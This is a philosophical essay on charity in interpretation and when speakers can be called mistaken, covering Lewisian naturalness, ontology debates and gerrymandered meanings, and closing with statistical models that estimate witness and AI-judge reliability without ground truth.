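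The same is true of people who deny that the traveller knows the time. They are aware that the clock has stopped and that he was lucky, and a hearer can learn from their denial that something was wrong with how he got his belief. They resemble the community that uses one word for root vegetables and a rare mushroom. Weatherson's view would gain support if people withdrew their judgement after seeing how complicated the rival definitions are. But Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, reports that accommodating the counterexamples is still a nearly universal concern among philosophers who study knowledge. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Weatherson's defence and adds a new one, but concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

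Weatherson was applying Lewis's theory, but Lewis did not draw Weatherson's conclusion. Weinberg recalls that Lewis named Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel as the two who may have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory. Weatherson's later reading of Lewis also weakens the argument, since it treats the balance of use and naturalness as only a rule of thumb. If naturalness works through what it is reasonable to believe, a defender of the argument has to say what false belief we have about the traveller besides the belief that he doesn't know.

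### Sider and Hirsch on what exists

Some metaphysicians attribute a far more widespread error to ordinary speakers. Universalists hold that any objects make up a further object. If we count the prospector's ten lumps and every whole made from two or more of them, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 objects on his table, including one composed of lumps 1 and 8. He would deny that it exists. Nihilists hold that nothing is composed of anything else, so there are only particles arranged in the shape of lumps. He would disagree with that too.

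It is tempting to think that the two sides mean different things by "lump" or "table". Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, shows that this isn't the source of the dispute. Suppose a world contains just two particles. Universalists say that it contains at least three things, since the particles compose a third, and nihilists say that it doesn't. The disputed sentence can be written with only logical vocabulary:

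∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z)

The two sides agree about "and", "not" and "is the same as". If they are talking past each other, they must mean different things by "there is".

Extending Lewis's reasoning about predicates, Sider thinks that one meaning of "there is" matches the structure of the world better than any other. Our past use of "everything" is compatible with meanings that behave strangely in sentences nobody has yet used, just as past sums are compatible with quaddition. Sider argues that if natural structure excludes the strange meanings of "plus" and "green", it should also exclude those of "everything". Ordinary people may then express the best-matching meaning by "there is", even if it doesn't fit perfectly with how they talk. In that case, studying their usage won't reliably tell us what exists, and we have to compare theories by simplicity and fit with the rest of what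 we know, much as scientists do.

Hirsch answers by asking how we would interpret other communities. Sud and Manley, in *Quantifier Variance*, describe a tribe whose members speak as though nihilism were obviously true, saying that there are particles arranged table-wise but no tables. Suppose the members also walk around these arrangements, eat at them and mend them when they break. If tables exist and the tribe's sentences mean what ours do, its members are denying the existence of things in front of their eyes. It is far more plausible that their "there are" has a narrower meaning than ours.

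Telling a mistake apart from a different meaning relies on two further kinds of charity. Charity to perception means presuming that people's reports of what they see are generally accurate. Charity to understanding means presuming that competent speakers don't keep making simple conceptual mistakes. Hirsch applies both to English. If people could have spoken a language in which "There are tables, but nothing is composed of lumps 1 and 8" is true, and they actually talk this way, then they speak that language. Universalists and nihilists who contradict them in plain English are therefore wrong.

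Sider objects that the translations this requires are "hostile", because neither side would accept them. Two people arguing about whether geese live by the bank will stop when they learn that one meant a river bank and the other a financial one. But a universalist won't accept that "There is a thing composed of lumps 1 and 8" means only that lump 1 and lump 8 both exist, because he thinks he has asserted that a third thing exists. Sider grants that this doesn't refute his opponents, who can say the universalist is trying to ask a question that doesn't exist.

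Hirsch's reply about naturalness is more damaging. Even on Lewis's theory, use often outweighs naturalness, since words like "game" don't stand for anything very natural. Sider needs a constraint strong enough to override what nearly everyone says about the objects around them, but Hirsch finds no support for one in what we know about language.

*Is Ontological Revisionism Uncharitable?* suggests that people may be wrong to believe in tables but still reasonable, because they were taught to and it is reasonable to believe what others tell us. This would explain how a false belief could spread, but not what misled the first people who held it. People who thought that the sun was not a star were misled because it looks much larger and brighter than the stars, and better evidence could change their minds. But someone who believes in tables expects to see and feel exactly what a nihilist expects,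 so no observation would lead him to retract. He also communicates perfectly with other speakers. Since he shows none of the usual signs of a mistake, it is much more plausible that he means something else by "there are" than that he is wrong.

Sider has since become more sympathetic to a fallback that doesn't require ordinary speakers to be wrong. In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, Sider (2014) allows that charity may outweigh naturalness in everyday English. Metaphysicians could then debate in a language he calls Ontologese, which is like English except that "there is" is stipulated to have whatever meaning best matches the structure of the world. Hirsch objects that speakers can't exempt their words from charity just by stipulating it. He compares the metaphysicians to a religious community that stipulates that interpreters must be more charitable to its sincere religious statements than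 to its secular ones.

Sider replies that scientists do something similar all the time. If the ordinary meaning of "simultaneous" required that two events simultaneous with a third be simultaneous with each other, physicists could agree to ignore that requirement and ask what time is really like. He thinks words such as "charge" already work this way, while the meanings of words such as "sofa" and "game" follow use much more closely. On the fallback, universalists and nihilists can still disagree about what exists, and one side may be badly mistaken. But when the prospector says in English that there are ten things on his table and none of them is made of lumps 1 and 8, he may well be right.

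## Is naturalness either necessary or sufficient for attributing error?

Lewis's answer to Putnam works only if the interpretations that make a speaker right about everything are less natural than the ordinary one. In our examples they usually were, because we built them by adding exceptions to an ordinary meaning, as in "gold or lump 8". According to Williams, naturalness rules out permuted interpretations, such as the one on which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, for much the same reason. We can describe a permuted interpretation only by describing the ordinary one and adding the permutation, so if the ordinary description has n symbols, the permuted one has at least n + 1. Lewis's theory still allows for a shorter description. But Williams's main worry is about interpretations that don't start from ordinary meanings.

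### An interpretation in arithmetic

In 1949 the logician Leon Henkin showed how to build a model of any consistent theory out of the theory's own words. Williams illustrates the method with a theory of two sentences, which state that something is a dog and that something is not a dog.

We first name an example of each, say "Fido" for a dog and "Betsy" for something that isn't one. We then enlarge the theory until it contains, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. Where the original theory leaves a question open, we may answer it either way as long as we avoid contradictions. Next, we group two names together if the enlarged theory implies that they name the same thing, and let each name refer to its own group. "Dog" applies to a group exactly when the enlarged theory contains "N is a dog" for a name N in that group. It therefore applies to the group containing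 "Fido" and not to the one containing "Betsy", so both original sentences are true.

As with the feather and the anvil, we can then copy the pattern onto other objects. If we use numbers, "Fido" refers to 0, "Betsy" refers to 1, and "dog" applies only to 0.

We can make the prospector infallible by starting with everything he holds true, including the sentence "Lump 8 is gold". Williams starts only with platitudes, which wouldn't include this one. But the enlarged theory has to contain either that sentence or its negation, and if the platitudes don't settle which, we can choose the one he accepts.

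This interpretation threatens Lewis's view only if its description is short enough to compete. So Williams requires the speaker's theory to be consistent with there being only finitely many things. Our own theory may not meet this condition, since most of us think there are infinitely many numbers, but a more cautious community could be agnostic about numbers and about whether space is infinitely divisible. If their theory has a model with n things, we can interpret it as being about the numbers below n and define each word by listing the numbers it applies to. A word like "gold" needs at most n entries, and a relation like "heavier than" at most n². The whole list is finite, and its length doesn't depend on what the world is made of.

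Lewis measures naturalness by the length of a definition in terms of the fundamental properties of physics, so the length of the ordinary interpretation depends on which properties are fundamental. Williams imagines worlds just like ours down to the level of quarks, but in which quarks consist of smaller particles, and those perhaps of smaller ones still. Each extra layer lengthens the definition of "gold" and of every other word for ordinary things.

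Suppose a theory needs 100 objects and has 1,000 one-place predicates, so the arithmetical lists have at most 100,000 entries. Suppose also that the ordinary interpretation needs 40,000 connectives if quarks are fundamental, and that each further layer doubles this number.

| Fundamental layer | Ordinary interpretation | Arithmetical interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Quarks | 40,000 | at most 100,000 |
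| One layer below quarks | 80,000 | at most 100,000 |
| Two layers below quarks | 160,000 | at most 100,000 |

Both interpretations fit the theory perfectly, so the shorter one ranks higher. In the last of these worlds, people look and behave exactly as we do, but on Lewis's measure their words refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. He claims only that the arithmetical interpretation ranks above every sensible one in them, not that it is the best.

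It is hard to believe that whether people are talking about gold or about numbers could depend on whether quarks have parts. We also know neither length for the actual world, so we have no good reason to think that our world isn't Pythagorean. If it is, the prospector may be right about lump 8, and so may anyone else whose beliefs are consistent and don't require infinitely many things.

Timothy Bays pointed out an apparent tension in the argument. An interpreter who uses arithmetic is committed to infinitely many numbers, while the theory he interprets must allow for finitely many things. Williams replied that this may prevent us from interpreting ourselves in this way, but not from interpreting someone who has no view about numbers. That reply is enough here, because we usually attribute errors to other people.

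Williams suggests that Lewis could avoid Pythagorean worlds by allowing perfectly natural properties at larger scales, such as one for each chemical or biological kind. The definition of "gold" would then stay short no matter how many layers lay below. But Williams finds it embarrassing to add so much to our picture of the world just to solve a local problem about meaning.

### The beer in the fridge

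Weatherson rejects the arithmetical interpretation because it doesn't explain what hearers do. In his example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. The obvious explanation is that Daniels trusts O'Leary and now believes the beer is there. If they were speaking the arithmetical language, O'Leary would have told him that a complicated mathematical structure has a certain feature, which would give Daniels no reason to walk to the fridge.

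Weatherson also has an argument about the speaker, which he trusts less. O'Leary probably doesn't know enough mathematics to assert such a thing reasonably, even if he is looking at the beer. But Lewis identified what someone believes with the possibilities they haven't ruled out, and a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so on Lewis's account O'Leary already believes every mathematical truth. This helps the argument about the hearer, because a claim that is true in every possible world rules nothing out, so learning it couldn't change where Daniels expects to find the beer.

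Michael Morreau objected that walking to the fridge might be a remark in a sign language, and a sensible reply to O'Leary's mathematics. Weatherson answered with an action that is harder to interpret as a remark. When the mayor of New York announced that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated because of a hurricane, Weatherson left with his family, including an infant. People wouldn't do that to make a mathematical remark, especially to a mayor who couldn't see it.

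This argument works however many layers matter has, because people in Pythagorean worlds walk to fridges and flee hurricanes as we do. But it doesn't defend the direct route, on which meaning is use plus naturalness. If "use" covers only the observable circumstances in which people utter a sentence, Weatherson thinks that adding naturalness won't exclude the numbers. If it also covers the beliefs that hearers form and the actions those beliefs make reasonable, then naturalness has already helped to determine those beliefs, and adding it separately contributes nothing. He therefore defends Lewis's indirect route and concedes that Williams is right about the direct one.

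### Comparing the lengths

In *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, Drobňák (2021) defends the direct comparison instead. He agrees that the arithmetical interpretation fits the speaker's theory whatever matter is made of, but denies that its naturalness is also independent of what matter is made of. Fit depends on which numbers are on each list, but naturalness depends on how we define those numbers in fundamental terms. He thinks that if we can't connect the numbers to any fundamental properties, the interpretation has no degree of naturalness and can't be included in the comparison. He compares it to a theory that explains consciousness by a divine spark. Scientists exclude this theory, rather than ranking it below theories about brain mechanisms, because nobody can test it.

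Williams had assumed that mathematics either has perfectly natural notions of its own or can at least be defined in perfectly natural terms, with definitions whose length is the same in every world. Drobňák replies that if mathematics has its own fundamental notions, the lengths of the two interpretations' definitions are measured in different units. If the arithmetical interpretation needs 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms and the ordinary one needs 2,500 in physical terms, we can't conclude that the first is more natural. We can compare a high jump measured in centimetres with one measured in inches by converting the units, but nobody has a conversion rate for mathematics and physics.

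He therefore requires us to define all the candidates in terms of the same fundamental properties. If these are physical, he expects the arithmetical interpretation to lose. We could define a number only by its role in some larger theory, so its definition would have to include the definitions of other terms in that theory. The ordinary interpretation needs such definitions for only some of its words.

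The difficulty with this reply is that people do talk about numbers. The prospector may say that there are ten lumps on the table and that seven is a prime number. An interpretation of his whole language has to give meanings to both "lump" and "prime", so its total length combines physics with mathematics. If we can't add the two, the ordinary interpretation doesn't have a total length either. And if two candidate interpretations aren't comparable, naturalness can't favour the ordinary one.

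Drobňák also argues that the main function of language is to represent the world around us, so an interpretation that makes it represent something else gets that function wrong. That is a better reason to reject the numbers, but it concerns what people use language for, not the length of definitions.

### A mistake that nobody ever discovers

Looking at what people do rules out numbers, but not readings that differ from the ordinary one only in cases nobody checks. Suppose the prospector denied that lumps 9 and 10 were gold because he had tested them with acid, and that nobody ever tests lump 8. A thing is "glod" if it is gold or pyrite that nobody ever tests.

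| Lumps | Material | Gold? | Glod? | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | gold | yes | yes | "gold" |
| 8 | pyrite, never tested | no | yes | "gold" |
| 9 and 10 | pyrite, tested | no | no | "not gold" |

If his word "gold" means glod, he is right about all ten lumps. His willingness to accept correction doesn't count against this reading, because if someone had tested lump 8, it wouldn't have been glod, and he would have been right to take back his verdict.

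Naturalness gives a simple reason to reject the reading. On the earlier score, with a weight of 5 per connective, gold scores 1 for its one error. "Gold, or pyrite and not ever tested" has no errors but three connectives, so it scores 15, even if we treat "ever tested" as a simple term. Anyone who does without naturalness needs another explanation of why the prospector is wrong about lump 8.

### Causes

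A causal theory of reference allows for error because something other than a word's referent can cause a particular use of the word, as pyrite did in the case of lump 8. The theory excludes the arithmetical interpretation, since numbers don't cause anyone to say anything. Williams thinks that permutation arguments also fail against causal theories, although a more limited indeterminacy may remain. He mentions an argument of Quine's. In its best-known example, whenever a rabbit causes someone to use a word, the rabbit's attached parts do too.

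But every nugget from which the prospector learned the word "gold" was both gold and glod, so we can't tell which property he is talking about by tracing his use of the word back to those nuggets.

A causal theorist can answer that the nuggets affected him by being gold. They were heavy and yellow because of the atoms they contained, and whether anyone would ever test them made no difference to how they looked or felt. This is a good reason to exclude glod, but it relies on a distinction between properties that affect what a thing causes and properties it merely happens to have. Lewis used natural properties to draw that distinction. A causal theorist could treat causal relevance as basic and never mention naturalness, but would still rely on an objective difference between gold and glod.

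Causes also don't favour gold over yellow glitter as the meaning of the prospector's word "gold". The glitter most directly causes him to say "gold", and lump 8 has it. If his word means things with that glitter, he is right about lump 8. Causal theorists have proposed several ways to exclude such readings, including Dretske's learning period and Fodor's asymmetric dependence, but we have seen that these have difficulties too.

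Another problem for causal theories is their scope. Williams thinks a good theory of meaning should apply to every kind of word, including prepositions and words like "very", but causal theories concentrate on names and simple predicates.

### Perception and ordinary charity

Schwarz thinks we could drop naturalness from Lewis's theory without much loss, because everyday psychology already contains most of what an interpreter needs. It includes principles about perception, for example that people with good eyesight who are facing a herd of elephants will come to believe there are animals nearby. It also includes presumptions about what people want and expect, such as the presumption that they don't crave mud. That presumption can't depend on naturalness, since mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup.

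Schwarz suggests treating Mary's soup in the same way. It is simply part of everyday psychology that people don't believe soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis derived this from a general presumption in favour of natural contents, and left it to physicists to discover which properties are natural. Schwarz doubts that everyday psychology gives physicists such authority over what people think.

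He separately explains how people could have been wrong to call whales fish, if they were. Speakers know that looking like a fish isn't enough, because a fish must also resemble other fish in constitution and ancestry. That requirement is part of what they mean by "fish", so calling a whale a fish is a mistake by their own standard. Similarly, the prospector may use "gold" to mean the same metal as some familiar samples. If so, he is wrong about lump 8, whatever naturalness contributes, if anything, to meaning in general.

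This explanation has two advantages over the direct route. It applies only to words that people use in this way, and "bachelor" is not one of them. Nobody could discover that a man isn't a bachelor by finding that typical bachelors share some hidden feature that he lacks. The explanation also avoids giving words meanings that no speaker knows about. Schwarz imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. On the direct route, the word might apply only to members of the administration, because they form a far more natural class, even though everyone who uses the word intends it to include the number.

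An interpreter who favours glod can still say that, by "the same metal", the prospector means a relation that holds between gold and untested pyrite. Schwarz could correctly reply that people don't sort metals by whether anyone will ever test them. But we could build a similar property from almost any condition, such as never being tested on a Monday. Everyday psychology can't contain a separate presumption against each of these properties, so they must have something general in common. Schwarz himself doesn't think a subjective standard of naturalness is hopeless. Lewis thought it was circular, because a theory that explains what thoughts are about can't begin from our own thoughts about what is natural. On either view, an interpreter has to rank some properties above others.

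Schwarz is also willing to accept more indeterminacy than Lewis. Lewis held that sentences too long for anyone to understand get their meanings from the most natural extension of the rules that govern shorter ones. Schwarz replies that no convention covers such sentences, and that leaving their meaning open does little harm. He thinks our words obviously have fairly determinate meanings, but he considers the belief that their meanings are perfectly determinate a mere prejudice.

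We can't be so relaxed about glod. If nothing settled whether "gold" meant gold or glod, nothing would settle whether the prospector was wrong about lump 8. An interpreter could raise the same doubt about any other mistake that nobody ever discovers.

### Knowledge instead of truth

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson proposes that a charitable interpreter should maximise how much speakers know, rather than how much of what they believe is true. One of his examples is a man who thinks he can read people's characters and histories in their faces. The man forms many beliefs about a stranger from her face, all of them false. By coincidence, they are all true of another woman, whom he has never seen or heard of. If we maximise truth, we should say that his beliefs are about this other woman. But he wouldn't know any of them to be true even then, so Williamson's standard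 gives us no reason to interpret him that way. He does know a few things about the woman in front of him, such as where she is standing, so his beliefs are about her and most of them are false.

We can apply the same test to the prospector. Suppose he is generally good at recognising gold and knows the results of his acid tests.

| Reading | True verdicts | Verdicts he knows to be true |
|---|---|---|
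| Gold | 9 | 9 |
| Glod | 10 | 9 |

Lump 8 is glod only because nobody will ever test it, and he has no evidence about whether anyone will. If he believes it is glod, he is right by luck. The glod reading therefore loses its advantage, but it still does as well as the gold reading.

His general beliefs may decide between the two interpretations. An assayer has analysed several nuggets for him, and he believes that gold contains no sulphur. If "gold" means gold, he knows this. If it means glod, his belief is false, because lump 8 is pyrite, which contains sulphur. But the interpreter can make the belief true by reinterpreting "sulphur" so that it doesn't apply to the sulphur in untested pyrite. We then have to ask whether a few analyses would have been enough for him to know it.

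They surely wouldn't, but to explain why, we have to say which generalisations a few observed cases can support. That was Goodman's question about green and grue. Williamson doesn't define knowledge in terms of anything more basic, so he can say that the prospector would lack knowledge without explaining why. His rule gives the right answer without mentioning naturalness, but only because it relies on a prior difference between good and bad generalisations.

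The rule can also attribute too little error to an unreliable speaker. Suppose the prospector confuses gold with pyrite so often that he doesn't know that lumps 1 to 7 are gold, although he happens to be right. He does know that they are yellow and glitter. Maximising knowledge may then favour taking "gold" to mean something yellow that glitters, which would make him right about lump 8. Davidson had already argued that error needs a background of true belief, and Williamson's rule strengthens this requirement to knowledge.

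### Reasons

Williams returns to the problem in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), where he proposes that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them as rational as possible, given their evidence and dispositions to act. He means substantive rationality, which includes believing what the evidence supports and acting on good reasons. Structural rationality requires only that someone's beliefs, desires and choices fit together, and the collector who pays to protect the unseen emeralds is equally coherent on both interpretations.

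On this view, the prospector is wrong about lump 8 because he responded reasonably to misleading evidence. The glitter gave him a good reason to believe that the lump was gold, but no reason to start sorting metals by whether anyone would ever test them. The view also leads to Weatherson's conclusion about the hurricane, since a fact about numbers is not a good reason to leave home.

This is close to Lewis's sophisticated charity, but Williams can begin with facts about what is reasonable and leave open whether anything about natural properties explains them. Suppose physicists discovered that the fundamental properties are unlike what we expect, so that the definition of gold is far longer than we thought. The glitter would still be good evidence of gold, and the prospector would still be wrong. The view still needs a ranking of generalisations as more or less reasonable, which Weatherson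 called epistemic naturalness.

The drawback is that Williams can't then explain reasonableness by what the person thinks or means, since the theory uses reasonableness to explain thought and meaning. If a sceptic proposes a different standard, on which it is reasonable to expect unseen emeralds to be blue, Williams needs a reason to say that ours is right.

### Is truth better than a gerrymandered substitute?

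Shamik Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value* raises a similar problem, "the problem of missing value", for anyone who believes in natural properties. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) describes philosophers such as Lewis and Sider as holding that we ought to use natural properties in our theories. Dasgupta objects that nobody has given an acceptable explanation of why natural properties deserve this preference, and calling them "natural" doesn't supply one.

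In *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Sider (2022) shows how the problem affects reference. If reference by its nature favours natural properties, we can define another relation, "shmeference", that favours gerrymandered properties in the same way, so that "gold" refers to gold but shmefers to glod. Since truth depends on reference, we can also define a substitute for truth based on shmeference. "Lump 8 is gold" is then false but has the substitute property. Why should the prospector care that it isn't true? In *Truth and Correspondence*, a draft of January 2026, Dasgupta raises his challenge about the value of truth itself, if we define truth in terms of naturalness.

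As long as lump 8 stays glod, we cannot show what was wrong with calling it "gold" by pointing out that false beliefs lead to bad results. A jeweller who bought the lump and melted it down would lose his money, but melting it down would be a test, and nobody ever tests lump 8.

According to Sider, Dasgupta accepts that we should use natural properties in our theories, and so prefer green to grue, but explains this by facts about human beings, such as Goodman's suggestion that we are used to making predictions with "green". Dasgupta recommends returning to something like Goodman's picture of the world as a "structureless mess" that we divide up for ourselves. Speakers could still make mistakes on this picture, because people who share a way of classifying things can judge one another by it. But if a community classified metals as gold or glod, we could say only that it lacked our habits.

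Sider first considers a simplified version of a reply by Jonathan Schaffer, on which bringing in the substitutes just changes the subject. The question was what scientists should aim for, so it is irrelevant that they bear some other relation to gerrymandered generalisations. Sider thinks this reply is ultimately right but premature. P. F. Strawson similarly answered the problem of induction by saying that relying on past experience is part of what we mean by "reasonable". But other people might become more convinced that the next raven won't be black each time they see a black one. They could say the same about their own word "reasonable", so Strawson's answer gives us no ground for thinking our standard is any less arbitrary than theirs.

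To meet this worry, Sider asks what makes a matter arbitrary, and considers the appletini, a drink made with apple liqueur and served in a martini glass. Suppose English speakers use "martini" so broadly that an appletini counts as one. Then an appletini is a martini, and it would still have been one if everyone had used the word more strictly, just as cats would still have had four legs if "cat" had meant ostrich. Yet the choice to count the drink as a martini seems arbitrary. Sider says this is because we could easily have given "martini" a different meaning that was just as natural and served the same purpose, but on which "an appletini is a martini" would have been false.

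He contrasts this with a case in which Mars has exactly one atom of lithium. Let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, we would have used the word in almost the same way, but "There is lithium on Mars" would have been false. Nobody thinks this makes it arbitrary whether there is lithium on Mars. Sider's explanation is that lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. A sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value changes on some alternative meaning that is as natural as the actual one.

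Sider then applies the test to the claim that scientists ought to look for simple generalisations about natural properties. He admits that he has no complete theory of this "ought", but he favours the idea that we ought to look for them because our world contains many true ones. His reply assumes only that the correct account mentions natural properties. A substitute for "ought" that mentioned gerrymandered properties instead would be less natural, so it couldn't make the original claim arbitrary. By the same reasoning, the prospector's mistake about lump 8 is as objective as the lithium on Mars, although we can define a substitute for truth on which he made no mistake.

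Dasgupta could repeat his challenge by defining a gerrymandered substitute for objectivity that favors the substitute for "ought". Sider replies that only his own set of concepts is natural. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that being natural is an advantage, and Sider doesn't expect it to. He wants to show that people who already believe in natural properties can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta, which is easier than convincing Dasgupta. He succeeds, but his reply doesn't give an interpreter who lacks that belief a reason to adopt it.

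## What must a statistical model assume before it can call testimony mistaken?

Suppose several doctors question the same patients and sometimes record different answers. The hospital wants to know how often each doctor records a wrong answer, but nobody has a list of the correct ones. The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method for this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It treats each correct answer as a latent variable, a quantity that is never observed and must be inferred from the data. Like Davidson's interpreter, the method has one kind of observation and two unknowns, here the correct answers and the doctors' reliability.

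The calculation alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each doctor's reliability. It commonly starts by guessing that the majority is right about each question, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. Comparing each doctor's answers with this guess gives an estimate of that doctor's reliability, and giving more weight to reliable doctors then produces a new guess. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but a bad first guess can lead to a bad final result.

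The method also assumes that doctors' errors are conditionally independent: once we fix the correct answer, one doctor's response gives no further information about another's. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), this is the key assumption.

### Three witnesses

Three prospectors, Ann, Ben and Cal, look at a large number of lumps, half gold and half pyrite, and say whether each one is gold. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%, on both kinds of lump, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ann and Ben agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the lumps. Ann and Cal agree on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%.

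Someone who has only their answers can run this calculation backwards. For a witness who is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1. This is 1 for a perfect witness, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two witnesses then agree at this rate:

agreement = (1 + a₁a₂) / 2

If we double each agreement rate and subtract 1, we get the products a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third leaves only her reliability:

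a₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So a₁ is 0.8 and Ann is right 90% of the time. Ben's 80% and Cal's 60% follow from the other products. We need all three witnesses, because Ann and Ben's 74% agreement alone would fit accuracies of 100% and 74% just as well as 90% and 80%.

The model can now say who is probably mistaken about a particular lump.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Share of lumps | Probability that this person is right |
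|---|---|---|
| Cal | 30% | 4% |
| Ben | 14% | 23% |
| Ann | 12% | 60% |

They all agree on the remaining 44% of lumps, and they are right about 98% of those. When Ann disagrees with both the others, the model favors her answer over the majority's. Crude charity would instead accept the majority's answer on every lump, because that makes as many as possible of the thirty thousand answers about the ten thousand lumps true.

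Parisi and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of witnesses and to questions where yes and no are not equally common. They score yes as +1 and no as −1, and prove that the covariance of two witnesses' answers is (2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²). Here π is the average of a witness's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no, and b is the share of the first kind of question minus the share of the second. In our example b is zero, so the covariance is a₁a₂.

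Adding a fourth witness, Dot, also makes it possible to test the independence assumption, because there are now six agreement rates for four unknowns. If the errors are independent, the product for Ann and Ben times the product for Cal and Dot must equal the product for Ann and Cal times the product for Ben and Dot, because both come to a₁a₂a₃a₄. Dawid and Skene had no proof that the answers determine the reliabilities. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs for several versions of the model.

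### Swapping true and false

The equation a₁² = 0.64 has another solution, a₁ = −0.8. Ann is then right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cal 40%, and every lump we had counted as gold is pyrite. All the products stay the same because two minus signs cancel, and the probability of every combination of answers stays the same too. We therefore could not tell the two solutions apart by collecting more answers.

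Under the swapped solution, the prospectors might be very bad at recognising gold, or they might recognise it well and use "yes" to mean no. The model doesn't distinguish these cases, because its accuracy figures reflect both what people believe and what they mean by their answers.

Parisi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most witnesses do better than chance. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its calculation from a similar assumption, that each annotator's most likely label is the correct one. The search then tends to stay near that starting point rather than move to a solution with the labels exchanged.

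This is a weak form of charity, since we need only assume that Ann is right more than half the time and can infer the rest from the data. If Cal had been right 40% of the time, he would have agreed with Ann on 42% of the lumps and with Ben on 44%, and we would have inferred from the model that he was usually wrong.

### A shared myth

Now suppose none of the three has ever tested a lump. They all learned to recognise gold from the same local lore, a list of signs such as colour and glitter. Ann applies the lore correctly 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. They agree exactly as often as before, because the calculation didn't depend on the correct answers being about gold. The model therefore gives the same accuracies, but they now measure how often each prospector applies the lore correctly.

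Suppose the lore is wrong about 20% of the lumps, and the prospectors' slips are independent of its errors. Ann is then right about gold only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, Ben 68% and Cal 56%. If a piece of pyrite counts as gold according to the lore, and only Cal calls it pyrite, the model's probability that he is right is 4%.

Cal was right only because he misapplied the lore, but the model would treat an expert no better. Suppose Dot is a chemist who is never wrong. She disagrees with the lore about 20% of the lumps, so the model gives her an accuracy of 80%, the same as Ben's and lower than Ann's. When she corrects the lore and the others repeat it, the model counts her correction as a mistake. The test with four witnesses doesn't reveal the problem either, because everyone's departures from the lore are still independent of one another.

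Asking more people who learned the same lore would not help either. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that the consensus of a panel of predictive models is wrong only where at least half of the models share an error. Their predictions cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

A smaller group that shares a false belief is less of a problem. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 witnesses, some of them in a "cartel" whose answers tracked a target unrelated to the truth. Their method gives most weight to the strongest pattern of agreement, and its answers were still nearly perfect with 20 witnesses in the cartel. All the methods they tried failed once the cartel was too large. The witnesses' answers contain two patterns of agreement, and we have to assume that the stronger one tracks the truth. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining the scores of several AI judges,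 requires the same kind of choice. It separates true quality from hidden factors that influence several judges at once, and then has to identify which hidden variable is quality.

AI developers now often use language models to grade other models' answers, and these judges share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten such judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for averaging correlated errors gives the same result, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). By that formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

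### Contradictions and direct measurements

We saw earlier that an interpreter cannot make inconsistent beliefs true if the logical words keep their meanings, so contradictions can reveal errors even when we don't know the correct answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses contradictions to detect errors that two AI models share. Each model is asked about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error.

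When two models judge a pair of claims, one true and one false, both may accept the false claim and reject the true one. Without the correct answers, we can't distinguish them from two models that know the answer. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they contradict themselves by accepting the true claim as well. We can then be sure of a shared error only in those 6. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible, because in every other pair we can label the claims true and false so that the models share no false belief. In their experiments, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but contradictions established only that at least 11% were.

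*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that logical checks also cannot show that an answer key is correct. If agreement is all we have, it is better to leave open whether the labels are correct. *JABER* (2026), a method for labelling data with people and AI models, does this by treating correct labels and shared bias as two possible explanations of an agreement and updating their probabilities as new judgements come in.

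Direct measurement can do more. Suppose an assayer tests 20 lumps chosen at random. If the lore is wrong about 20% of all lumps, there is only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) that it is right about all 20. Rarer errors take more assays to find. If the lore were wrong about only 2% of lumps, 20 assays would find no errors about two times out of three, and we would need about 228 to reduce that risk to 1%.

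These figures assume that we know what the lore says about each lump, perhaps because someone has written it down. If we have only the answers of Ann, Ben and Cal, the model will be wrong about 10% of the lumps even if the lore is perfect, and about 26% if the lore is wrong as often as we supposed. In 20 assays, we would expect two mistakes in the first case and about five in the second, which is a much less decisive difference.

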